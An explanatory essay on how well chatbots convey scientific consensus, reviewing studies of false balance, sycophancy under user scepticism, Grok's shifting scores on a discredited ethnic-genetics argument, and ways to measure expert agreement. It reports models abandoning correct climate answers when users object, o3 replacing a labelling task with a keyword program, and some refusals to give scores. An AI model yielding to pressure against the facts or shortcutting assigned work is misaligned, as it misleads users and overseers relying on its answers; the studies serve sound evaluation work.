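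These findings are compatible, because an answer can be worded confidently and still be falsely balanced. For example, a reader looking for hesitation as a warning sign wouldn't find any in "Conventional and alternative treatments each have their strengths."

The comparison between chatbots is less reliable. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality didn't differ significantly among the five. The 29 may instead include both Grok's somewhat and highly problematic answers, which would make Grok a little worse than the average of about 25.

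Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they accept that this may have exaggerated how common such answers are. The systems are also old. Hedrih lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

Newer models have done better on a different medical task. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about respiratory illness, 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers were clinically acceptable, compared with 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74% of Grok 4.1's. Between 3% and 7% of the answers contained a major factual error. The two studies used different questions and marking schemes, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress. But the newer results make it unlikely that half of a current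 chatbot's answers to ordinary health questions are bad.

### When the user sounds sceptical

Many people who ask about a settled question already doubt the answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether that doubt pushes models into false balance. The study collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open-weight models in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

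Some questions were about a consensus finding, such as human activity being the main cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user stated a popular myth as a personal opinion. Cheon wrote each question in five wordings and varied the user's attitude, which could be neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

A judge scored every answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus. The scores barely changed with the user's attitude, and false balance stayed close to zero. To detect smaller shifts, Cheon counted phrases that assert a consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that set up two sides.

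On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one (a rate of 0.185 compared with 0.066). Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and its tone softened. Mistral hardly changed. A user who merely sounded concerned had almost no effect on any of the three, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism in particular.

Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, since a model can write "scientists agree" more often without arguing any better. As a check, an independent judge compared Llama's answers to sceptical and neutral users in pairs. It rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The effect looks real, though smaller than the tripling in phrase counts suggests.

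Llama was less steady on vaccines. The table shows how much its rate of consensus-asserting language changed when the user was strongly sceptical.

| Llama's task | Climate change | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a consensus finding | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Correcting a myth | +0.133 | −0.050 |

Cheon considers the −0.050 result the most serious, because it means Llama relied less on the consensus when correcting a vaccine myth for someone inclined to believe it. It doesn't show that Llama endorsed the myth or presented two sides, since a rebuttal can omit "experts agree" and still explain clearly why the myth is false. The weakening wasn't universal, and Qwen stated the facts about vaccines to sceptics much as it stated the facts about climate.

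The results differed again in longer conversations about climate change, in which the user grew steadily more sceptical over five turns and ended up sounding like a conspiracy theorist. Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its corrections of myths became firmer by 0.50 while its statements of fact weakened by 0.38. On some questions it went from the strongest assertion to the weakest. Qwen's average fell by 0.22. Mistral, which had not responded to scepticism in single questions, became more assertive.

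Cheon also trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity alone, whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifier was right every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time with Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it hardly registered the user's doubt, and that someone who tested only its answers would mistake this for firmness.

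That is a reasonable guess about Mistral, although its reaction over five turns shows that it could detect scepticism when there was enough of it. The evidence that the internal signal causes the behaviour is weaker. When Cheon replaced part of Llama's internal activity with that from the neutral version of the same question, the neutral behaviour returned in half the cases, which could easily be chance.

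### When the user disputes a correct answer

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* and presented it at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey. Its results look like the reverse of Cheon's. In one experiment, researchers asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed the correct answers. Every model eventually agreed with some false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. One claim that models accepted was that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Accuracy was about 90% on neutral questions and fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge.

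News outlets disagree about what the UNESCO report's most quoted figure, eight out of ten, measures. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight out of ten models changed their responses when users mildly disagreed. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten. UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation*, which relays an account in the *Guardian*, applies the figure only to answers that changed from right to wrong, reporting that eight in ten of those changed at the first objection.

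Only the *Guardian*'s version fits the other numbers. If models had given up eight in ten of their correct answers at the first objection, accuracy would have dropped from 90% to about 18%. Even after repeated objections, it fell only to between 55% and 59%. On these figures, the models abandoned between a third and two fifths of their correct answers, usually at the first objection, and kept the rest however often the user objected.

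That is still a bad result, and it differs from false balance. A model that ends up agreeing that carbon dioxide isn't the main cause is presenting the fringe claim as fact rather than as one of two sides.

In the same report, researchers gave models new evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted an established claim. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. A model needs this skill to notice when a consensus is starting to shift. Accuracy also depended on the language of the question. It averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so answers were wrong almost twice as often in Swahili.

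### Does the method explain the difference?

The two studies differ in nearly every respect that might matter.

| | Cheon | UNESCO and UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small open-weight models | Fifteen models |
| When the user objects | Before the model has answered | After the model has answered correctly |
| What the user does | Expresses doubt or repeats a myth | Disputes the answer or offers an invented claim |
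| What counts as giving way | Weaker wording or a lower score | Agreeing with something false |

The timing of a user's doubt probably matters. If a user says "I think this is overblown" before asking a question, the model can still give the answer it would have given anyway. If the user instead rejects an answer, the model must either repeat itself or back down, and backing down will seem helpful if it treats the objection as a sign that it made a mistake.

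*Not One Belief* (2026) supports this. Challenges that offered no new answer, such as "Are you sure?", made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. The models therefore weren't checking their work, since that would have fixed some errors. When users did propose an answer to a short factual question, nearly all of the persuasive effect came from the proposed answer itself. Cheon's doubtful users often proposed no answer, while the UCL researchers sometimes supplied a plausible fabrication.

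Even studies of sycophancy measure quite different things. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares their designs. One study opened with an invented biography of the user and then asked for an opinion, while others disputed the model's own answer or planted a wrong answer in the conversation and attributed it to the model. Some didn't test the model without pressure. Models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again, so these studies will count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of user pressure.

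Global Witness, a group that campaigns on climate change, tested chatbots using different user personas. Some chatbots shared climate disinformation with the personas that seemed open to it and recommended climate deniers to them, according to *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). Grok and ChatGPT both answered the personas inconsistently, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'*. Like Cheon's users, the personas revealed their views before getting an answer, but at least some chatbots still went along with them. A campaign group has an interest in striking examples, but the result is a reason not to attribute everything to when users reveal their views.

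How readily a chatbot adopts a user's wrong belief also depends on the model. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three Chinese models, with and without reasoning, on questions where the user stated a wrong belief. All three sometimes adopted it, but with reasoning on, Doubao gave about as many correct answers as it had before the belief was stated. Telling the models not to be sycophantic also improved Qwen's results by up to 7.2 percentage points. Cheon cites earlier work showing that sycophancy can increase with model size, so the small models in Cheon's study may have been less sycophantic than larger ones would be.

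Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast between the two results. The results are also closer than they first appear, because Llama and Qwen began to yield on climate change too when Cheon's users kept pressing for five turns. But the explanation is only plausible, in the sense of the previous section, because neither study put its models through the other's test. Someone could demonstrate it by asking the same models the same questions, with the doubt placed before the answer in one version and after it in the other. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It tests 19 models on claims from US climate assessments and varies the evidence they receive separately from the pressure the user applies.

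### One claim, two routes to the same model

Frank Salter, a former biologist, argues in *On Genetic Interests* that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests that migration threatens. He extends kin selection, the accepted idea that animals can pass on their genes by helping relatives, to whole ethnic groups. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject the extension. Genetic variation within an ethnic group is comparable to variation between groups, so the group isn't an extended family in any useful biological sense.

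In a conversation on X, Grok recommended Salter as a valid reference. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, 2026) then tested how four families of models would rate an argument like his, asking for a score from 0 to 100 based on present scientific consensus. Two other statements served as controls, and every model gave 95 to 100 to a basic fact about evolution and 0 to 5 to the discredited idea that parents directly pass on traits they acquire during life.

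The researchers repeated the test on four dates between October 2025 and February 2026. They used both the models' public websites and an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. The table shows average scores for the Salter argument in February 2026.

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
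| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the control statements as well as its rivals did, but it rated the Salter argument 75. Scarso and colleagues say that Grok's Fast models scored two to five times as high as all others. That slightly overstates the gap, since one small Gemini model had scored 45 in November. The other Grok models scored much like their competitors, so the difference lies in particular versions of Grok.

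On the website, Grok's scores also changed over time:

- In late October 2025, Grok 4 gave anything from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.
- By 8–11 November it gave a steady 70 to 75. Its API score was 24.8 on both dates.
- On 23–24 November, Grok 4.1 Fast gave 72 on the website and 75 through the API.
- In mid-February 2026, the same model still gave 75 through the API. On the website it gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen attempts, and 40 and 42 in the others.

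Scarso and colleagues attribute the first change to an unannounced update. On 7 November Elon Musk had shared a post about a new system prompt, though xAI published nothing official. A switch to a different model would explain the scores at least as well. Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 through the API later that month, so the website may have begun sending users' questions to it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, which supports the researchers' complaint that companies change these systems without telling anyone.

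They treat the zeros in February as a malfunction, partly because the models gave no reasoning with them. But the question asked for a number, and the models also gave the other discredited theory a zero, so the website may have started to reject the argument outright. However, one response gave 40 and then 0, which looks more like a fault.

Two models sometimes refused to give a score. On its website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times, on the grounds that a number would lend scientific credibility to an ideologically loaded claim. Through the API, it gave a score of 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February. Their successors gave scores without objecting. Scarso and colleagues think refusal was the most defensible response. Withholding the number is defensible, but readers also need to know that biologists reject the argument,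 which a bare refusal wouldn't tell them.

The study covers one argument, and a single score for it is hard to interpret because the argument combines an accepted theory with an unsupported conclusion. A model that gave 25 might have been crediting the theory, while one that gave 0 might have been judging the conclusion. Repeating the test twenty times at the least random setting also adds little when the answer is 15 every time. These limits don't explain the 70-point gap between two ways of accessing what is nominally the same model. Researchers who audit a chatbot only through its API, as most do, may be describing a system the public never uses.

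Grok's answers on climate change had shifted before. In 2025, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that its third version was promoting fringe views in a way that earlier ones hadn't, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. When a reporter asked Grok about this, its reply attributed the change to xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral. That may be true, but the reply is weak evidence because a model has no special access to its developer's reasons for changing it.

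### Do chatbots make thin evidence sound settled?

The UCL experiment and Cheon's both used only settled questions, so neither could detect overstated consensus. A chatbot that answered every question with complete certainty and never backed down would do very well in the UCL experiment. It would also do well in Cheon's, where more assertive language in response to doubt counts as robustness.

The best evidence of this error comes from summaries of research. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often dropped details that limited a finding. For example, "the treatment worked for the patients in this trial" might become "the treatment works". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even when prompted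 to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

This habit could lead to either error. If only one small study exists, dropping its limits makes a tentative result sound established. If two studies disagree because they looked at different people, dropping the limits makes them seem to contradict each other. The two findings on hormone therapy, for example, would become "hormones protect the heart" and "hormones harm the heart".

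Gemini gave one-sided answers to disputed questions in Cattan and colleagues' benchmark. This is more direct evidence, although specialists may not have been evenly split on every question.

Models can also exaggerate the mainstream view. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, describes a test based on statements about climate impacts from the 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Models frequently overestimated the impacts compared with the IPCC's experts, and more so when asked to answer as a climate scientist. The test covered the severity of the impacts, not how many scientists agree about them. But it shows that a model can be wrong about climate science without leaning towards the sceptics, and an audit looking only for climate denial would miss the error.

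Doctors have noticed something similar in diagnosis. A study quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) concluded that clinicians keep several possibilities open while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". This is only suggestive, because diagnosing a patient is different from assessing a scientific dispute. The confident tone that Tiller and colleagues observed is suggestive too, especially on nutrition, where many popular questions have no firm answer. Their ratings can't show how often that confidence was the problem.

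The best-documented error is making concessions on a settled question, mainly on climate change and mostly when the user pushes. The evidence that chatbots offer false balance unprompted is weaker. Tiller and colleagues saw it in some health answers but grouped it with other faults, and Cheon saw almost none on climate change, vaccines or evolution. The strongest evidence that chatbots overstate consensus comes from their summaries of scientific papers, which isn't quite the same task as answering a question.

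The imbalance exists partly because some errors are easier to check than others. A rater can check an answer about vaccines against a known consensus, but has to know how confident specialists are to mark an answer as too confident. The smartphone panel provides one question that could test for overconfidence. Its experts found too little evidence on a minimum age of 16 for social media, so a chatbot that gave a parent a firm yes or no would be overstating what the experts know.

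## How can a model's estimate of expert agreement be checked?

To check a model's claim that "most specialists accept this", we need to know what the specialists think, and often nobody has asked them. For example, when a possible sign of alien life makes the news, journalists quote a handful of scientists. Vickers (2026), in *Could it be aliens*, points out that we usually don't know what the majority believes.

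The records that do exist measure different things, so a model can match one and contradict another.

| Record | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large surveys of scientists | How many agree with one exact statement | People who didn't reply, and the reasons for each answer |
| Standing panels | How one fixed group of prominent experts votes | Everyone outside the group |
| Literature counts | How many papers accept a claim | Scientists who publish little, and claims that papers no longer bother to state |
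| IPCC confidence terms | Evidence and agreement combined | Which of the two is weak |
| GRADE ratings of medical evidence | How certain the evidence is | How many experts agree |

### Surveys, panels and paper counts

In June 2023 a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists emailed a survey to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*). It asked them to rate one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey took about ten seconds, and nearly all the invitations came from someone at the scientist's own institution. About 34% replied, compared with between 7% and 25% in the similar surveys that the paper lists.

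Only 93.2% agreed, which looks low for a fact that hardly any scientist doubts. Some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, some tick "neutral" instead of leaving a question blank, and some enjoy being contrary. The wording also mattered. At Argentina's national research council, just 78% agreed, but when the researchers asked again with a new statement, that scientific evidence shows us that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of 143 respondents agreed.

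Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest using 93% as the baseline for a solid consensus measured with this method. Without it, a model that estimated 99% agreement would appear to be six points off, even though 99% is probably closer than 93% to what scientists believe about the virus.

People who didn't reply are a harder problem. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 answers and fell to 93.2% by the end, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. Agreement might have been even lower among scientists who never answered.

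The figure can also depend on whom the survey counts. It didn't for the cause of COVID-19, an easy question on which physicists agreed as often as everyone else. But in a 2021 survey of Earth scientists by Krista Myers and colleagues, 91% of all respondents agreed that humans are the main cause of global warming, compared with 100% of the most published climate specialists. A model could defend either number, so a fair test has to specify the group.

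A standing panel avoids some of these problems by asking the same people every time. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks a few dozen prominent economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. It publishes each member's vote and confidence by name, so readers can see who holds the minority view. In 2012, 2% of its American panel agreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, 81% disagreed, and the rest were unsure or gave no opinion. But the members come mostly from a few elite universities, so their views may differ from those of economists in general.

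Counting papers can measure expert agreement without a survey. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues sorted nearly 12,000 abstracts on climate change. About two thirds took no position on the cause of global warming, and 97% of the rest accepted that humans are causing it. The famous 97% therefore excludes most of the papers, and as a share of all the abstracts it would be about 33%. The exclusion is reasonable because a paper on melting glaciers doesn't need to restate why the planet is warming. A 2021 count by Mark Lynas and colleagues found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000.

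### Ratings of the evidence

Under guidance from 2010, IPCC authors rate their confidence in a statement from very low to very high. The rating combines their judgments of how much good evidence there is and how far that evidence and the experts agree. They don't count how many experts hold each view. "Medium confidence" can therefore mean that a few studies all agree or that many studies conflict, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether scientists are divided.

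GRADE, a system that many medical guideline groups use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, without considering whether experts agree. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the grade for problems such as bias, imprecise results or studies that contradict one another, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Doctors may all recommend a treatment with only low-certainty evidence, perhaps because the disease is deadly and nothing else works.

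Astrobiology has an extreme example of agreement without direct evidence. In 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues found a significant degree of consensus that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*). A model could truthfully report that most researchers expect alien life and that there is no direct evidence for it. A test that accepted only records of expert opinion, or only records of evidence, would mark half of that answer wrong.

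### How models did on IPCC statements

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest reports, each ending in a confidence label. They hid the labels on 300 of them and asked three models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. They left out very low because the reports contain almost no statements with that label. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 did best, at 44.3%, or 47.0% when given four labelled examples first. Three people without training in climate science scored about 36%.

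Lacombe and colleagues concluded that all three models were overconfident about statements in the low and medium categories. But any model that guessed poorly would look overconfident there, because there are more levels above those categories than below them. Random guesses would be one and a half levels too high on average for low-confidence statements, and one and a half levels too low for very-high-confidence statements. GPT-4's ratings were less than a tenth of a level too high on average across all statements, and its main problem was telling the levels apart. Only Cohere's Command-XL was strongly overconfident overall, by about 0.7 of a level.

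Those models are long obsolete, but the same team later reused the test to study whether reasoning before answering helps. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash different thinking budgets, which limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use for reasoning before it answers.

| Thinking budget | Correct labels |
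|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Best short budget (between 64 and 192 tokens) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens, the maximum | 41.7% |

The model also became more overconfident. Its average confidence was 6% above the experts' with no thinking and 21% above with 384 tokens of thinking. On a second test, using the cancer-risk categories a WHO agency assigns to chemicals and other exposures, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model started to reason.

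Lacombe and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that longer reasoning consistently worsens calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the evidence. They varied the reasoning budget for only one model, which Google has since replaced. At the maximum budget, it did exactly as well on the climate test as it had with no reasoning. The early gain of 3.3 points amounts to ten statements out of 300, so it could be chance. The drop to 35.7% is harder to attribute to chance.

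Searching the web had a far larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a bigger model, was right 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. The researchers take this to mean that models mostly lack information, not reasoning ability. But the IPCC reports are online, with the label printed after each sentence, and the study didn't check whether the search had found the answer there. Looking up an official assessment is a good way to answer a user's question, but it doesn't show that the model could judge the evidence when there is no assessment to look up. A repeat of the test could block the IPCC's text and pages that quote it.

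A model can also guess some answers from a statement's wording. OpenAI's o3 refused to label 300 statements one by one and instead wrote a short program that looked for certain words, choosing "medium" for sentences containing "suggest", for example. The program scored 40.7%, better than the human volunteers. A small model that the researchers trained on the other IPCC statements scored 53.7%, better than every chatbot that couldn't search. Good scores may therefore come partly from recognising cautious wording, which wouldn't help with a user's plainly worded question.

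### Scoring an estimate

Labels are easy to mark right or wrong, but a percentage can be slightly wrong or badly wrong. The invented example below shows two ways to measure the error. Suppose 90% of experts accept a claim and 10% reject it, and a model says they are split 50–50. The simplest measure is the gap, which is 40 percentage points. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions answer by answer:

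divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the share of experts who give an answer, *q* is the share the model estimated, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the 50–50 estimate, this gives:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The score is measured in nats. A perfect estimate scores 0, and there is no upper limit. A score of 0.37 means that the correct shares would make the answers of randomly chosen experts about 1.45 times as probable, on average, as the model's estimate did, because *e* to the power of 0.37 is about 1.45.

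| Model's estimate when experts split 90–10 | Gap in points | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 40 | 0.37 |
| 99–1 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 81–19 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 85–15 | 5 | 0.01 |

Two of these estimates are nine points off the 90–10 split, but 99–1 has almost five times the divergence of 81–19. This is because 99–1 turns one dissenter in ten into one in a hundred, while 81–19 nearly doubles the dissenters. An estimate of 100–0 would have an infinite divergence, so whoever runs the test needs to set a limit, such as treating 0% as 0.1%. Someone who cares most about false balance may prefer to use the gap in percentage points, since the divergence heavily penalizes models that leave out a small minority.

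The expert figure has an error of its own. If a random sample of 100 experts splits 90–10, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.059

If 90% of 100 randomly sampled experts agree with a claim, the margin of error is about six points. The true share could plausibly be between 84% and 96%, so the survey couldn't show that a model's estimate of 85% was wrong. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 860 experts, more than some specialties have. A small field is easier to measure if most of its experts reply. If the 100 experts were a random sample from a field of 120, the margin would be about 2.4 points. These margins cover only random sampling error, not errors caused by badly worded questions or by people who ignore the survey.

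Real experts also answer "neutral" and "don't know". In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about two announcements in 2025. One was about gases that life might produce on K2-18b, a planet outside the solar system. The other was about the spotted rock that Perseverance had drilled on Mars. The table shows their answers to whether scientists had "probably" found life in each case.

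| Answer | K2-18b | Martian rock |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Of the astrobiologists who answered, 45% rejected the claim about Mars. Leaving out the neutral answers raises that to 75%. The same model estimate could therefore be right or wrong by 30 points, depending on whether the grader counts neutral answers. Those answers are also ambiguous, because a neutral scientist may think the chances are even or may prefer not to speculate.

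Vickers and colleagues also converted each answer into a probability, from 5% for "strongly disagree" through 50% for "neutral" to 95% for "strongly agree". The average for the Martian rock was 41%, which estimates how likely the typical respondent thought it was that scientists had found life. It would be easy to misreport this as the share of scientists who thought life had been found, which was 15%.

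The safest test would give the model the exact statement the experts saw and ask it to estimate all five shares. It would also need many questions, some settled and some contested, because a model that always answered "90–10" would do well on a test of only settled questions. Published surveys may be in a model's training text, so new ones are better. The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028, and anyone could record models' predictions before the results come out.

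A model that gives the right number when asked may still mislead readers in an ordinary answer. If it writes "some scientists disagree", for example, readers might think that 5% or 50% of scientists do. To check for this, researchers could show the answer to volunteers, ask what share of experts they think accept the claim, and score their guesses in the same way.

### The origin of COVID-19

Many people have claimed to know what most experts think about where the COVID-19 pandemic started. John Halstead, a political philosopher who was making a documentary on the subject, wanted data, according to the medical news site Medical Brief. The resulting survey was published as *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024).

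The researchers invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 of them, in 47 countries. The respondents included 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists, and the other 16 were evolutionary geneticists or specialists in laboratory safety and security. The anonymous survey left out countries that the organisation Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, because scientists there might face pressure or retaliation. Leaving out these countries made the answers more trustworthy, but it also excluded the scientists closest to the first known cases.

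Each expert gave a probability that the virus had passed to people naturally from an animal. The average was 77% and the median was 90%. The average for a research-related accident was 21%. According to the report's chart, 136 of the 168 experts put a natural origin above 50%. Nine of the other 32 were at or very close to 50%, which leaves 23, or 14% of all the experts, who clearly favoured another origin.

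Applying the scoring method requires dividing the experts into the 81% who thought a natural origin more likely than not and the 19% who didn't. The three model estimates below are invented.

| Model's estimate | Gap in points | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 50–50 | 31 | 0.21 |
| 98–2 | 17 | 0.27 |

The model that treats the experts as evenly divided has the larger gap, but the model that treats the question as settled has the larger divergence, because it puts the minority at a fiftieth of the experts when it is nearly a fifth. A report on a model's performance should therefore give both figures.

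With 168 experts, the margin of error is again about six points, but the low response rate adds far more uncertainty. The 970 people who were invited but didn't reply might hold different views from those who did. If 60% of the non-respondents favoured a natural origin, the share among all 1,138 would be 63%. If 95% did, it would be 93%. The survey results are consistent with both figures. An even split among virologists and epidemiologists looks unlikely, though, because most of the non-respondents would have had to lean against a natural origin.

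Choosing different experts could also change the result. Virologists gave a natural origin an average probability of 82% and epidemiologists 72%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. People who study laboratory accidents know things that most virologists don't, but there were too few of them to analyse separately. Some respondents were also less well informed than they claimed. About a third said they were familiar with a study that didn't exist, which the questionnaire had listed alongside real ones.

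In early 2024, most of the virologists and epidemiologists who replied to the survey thought a natural origin more likely, but a sizable minority did not, and many on both sides were unsure. Only 42 of the 168 put the probability of a natural origin above 95%, and 51% said that major gaps in knowledge remained. Belief in an accidental origin was a minority position rather than fringe dissent. A model's figure might differ today for a good reason, because experts may have changed their minds since.

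### Can several models stand in for a panel?

Surveys are slow, and most disputes will never have one. Putting a question to several models and treating them as a panel of experts would be much cheaper. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, took a similar approach, asking nine models from eight companies to place 80 political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on 21-point scales, one of which ran from favouring a religious state to favouring a secular one. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

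Gara warns that this shows only that the ratings are reproducible. Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, and comparing the models won't reveal them. No independent human experts had yet rated the parties. In a small trial, one model rated some of the parties again using documents such as party platforms, and its scores moved by 3.7 points on average. Without the documents, different models typically differed by only about two points. Their agreement may therefore have come more from shared training than from what the parties had written. American and Chinese models also gave similar scores, but that doesn't rule out an error they all share.

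A standard formula shows how little a larger panel helps when its members make similar mistakes. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth this many independent raters:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* were 0.8, for example, nine models would be worth 1.2 independent raters, and a hundred would be worth 1.25. If *r* were 0.1, nine models would be worth five. Nobody can calculate *r* from the models' answers alone, because finding their errors requires knowing the right answers.

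Human panels can share mistakes too. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because they have heard of the city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that others will get it wrong. Their method therefore asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. If 35% say no but the group predicted that only 25% would, the method picks "no" because it is more popular than predicted.

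McCoy and Prelec's method wouldn't correct an error that every model in a panel had learned, because none of them would have the better information. The method is also meant to find the truth even when the majority is wrong, whereas a model that describes a dispute has to report what the majority thinks, right or wrong.

Disagreement among models is more useful because it can expose a badly worded question. Gara's models split over whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government in 2024, was for or against "the regime". Five scored it as strongly against and four as strongly in favour. Their answers agreed on the facts, but in some "the regime" meant the government the group had toppled, and in others it meant the one the group now runs. Researchers could use a panel of models to find ambiguous wording before they survey people.

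Even a small survey of experts would check a model's estimate better than asking more models would. If 30 randomly chosen experts split 90–10, the margin of error is about 11 points, which is enough to show that nine models were all wrong to estimate a 50–50 split.

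## How can a model's explanation of a dispute be checked?

A survey can establish how many experts accept a claim, but experts often also disagree about why the claim is disputed. One researcher may blame the other side's sample, while the other side blames her statistics and a third person thinks they are using the same word for different things. A model's explanation can therefore match one of these accounts and contradict the others.

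In medicine, systematic reviews collect and assess all the research on a question, and the Jadad algorithm helps doctors choose between reviews that conflict. It takes them through the ways the reviews might differ, to find the one with the best evidence. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* repeated other researchers' uses of the algorithm and ended up with a different review in 62% of cases. The raters found the algorithm easy to use, but its instructions leave a lot to judgement, and some of the original researchers hadn't followed the steps in order. If trained reviewers using the same procedure differ this often, a model's explanation can't be checked against a single expert's account.

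### How expert disagreement limits a score

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It can be used, for example, when two experts read the same 100 explanations and accept or reject each one.

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 50 | 15 |
| Expert A rejects | 10 | 25 |

They agree on 75 of the 100. But A accepts 65% and B accepts 60%, so if they chose at random at those rates, both would accept 39% (0.65 × 0.60) and both would reject 14% (0.35 × 0.40). They would agree on 53% by luck. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the most it could have been:

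(0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

Even if the rate of agreement stays the same, kappa drops when nearly all the marks are the same. If A had accepted 85 explanations and B 80, chance agreement would be 71%, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.14. It is best to report both kappa and the percentage agreement.

Low agreement among experts also limits how well a perfect model could score. Suppose every dispute has one of two equally common causes, and experts identify the right one 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36. A model that was always right would match any one expert only 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.60. Another model could score higher only by sharing some of that expert's mistakes.

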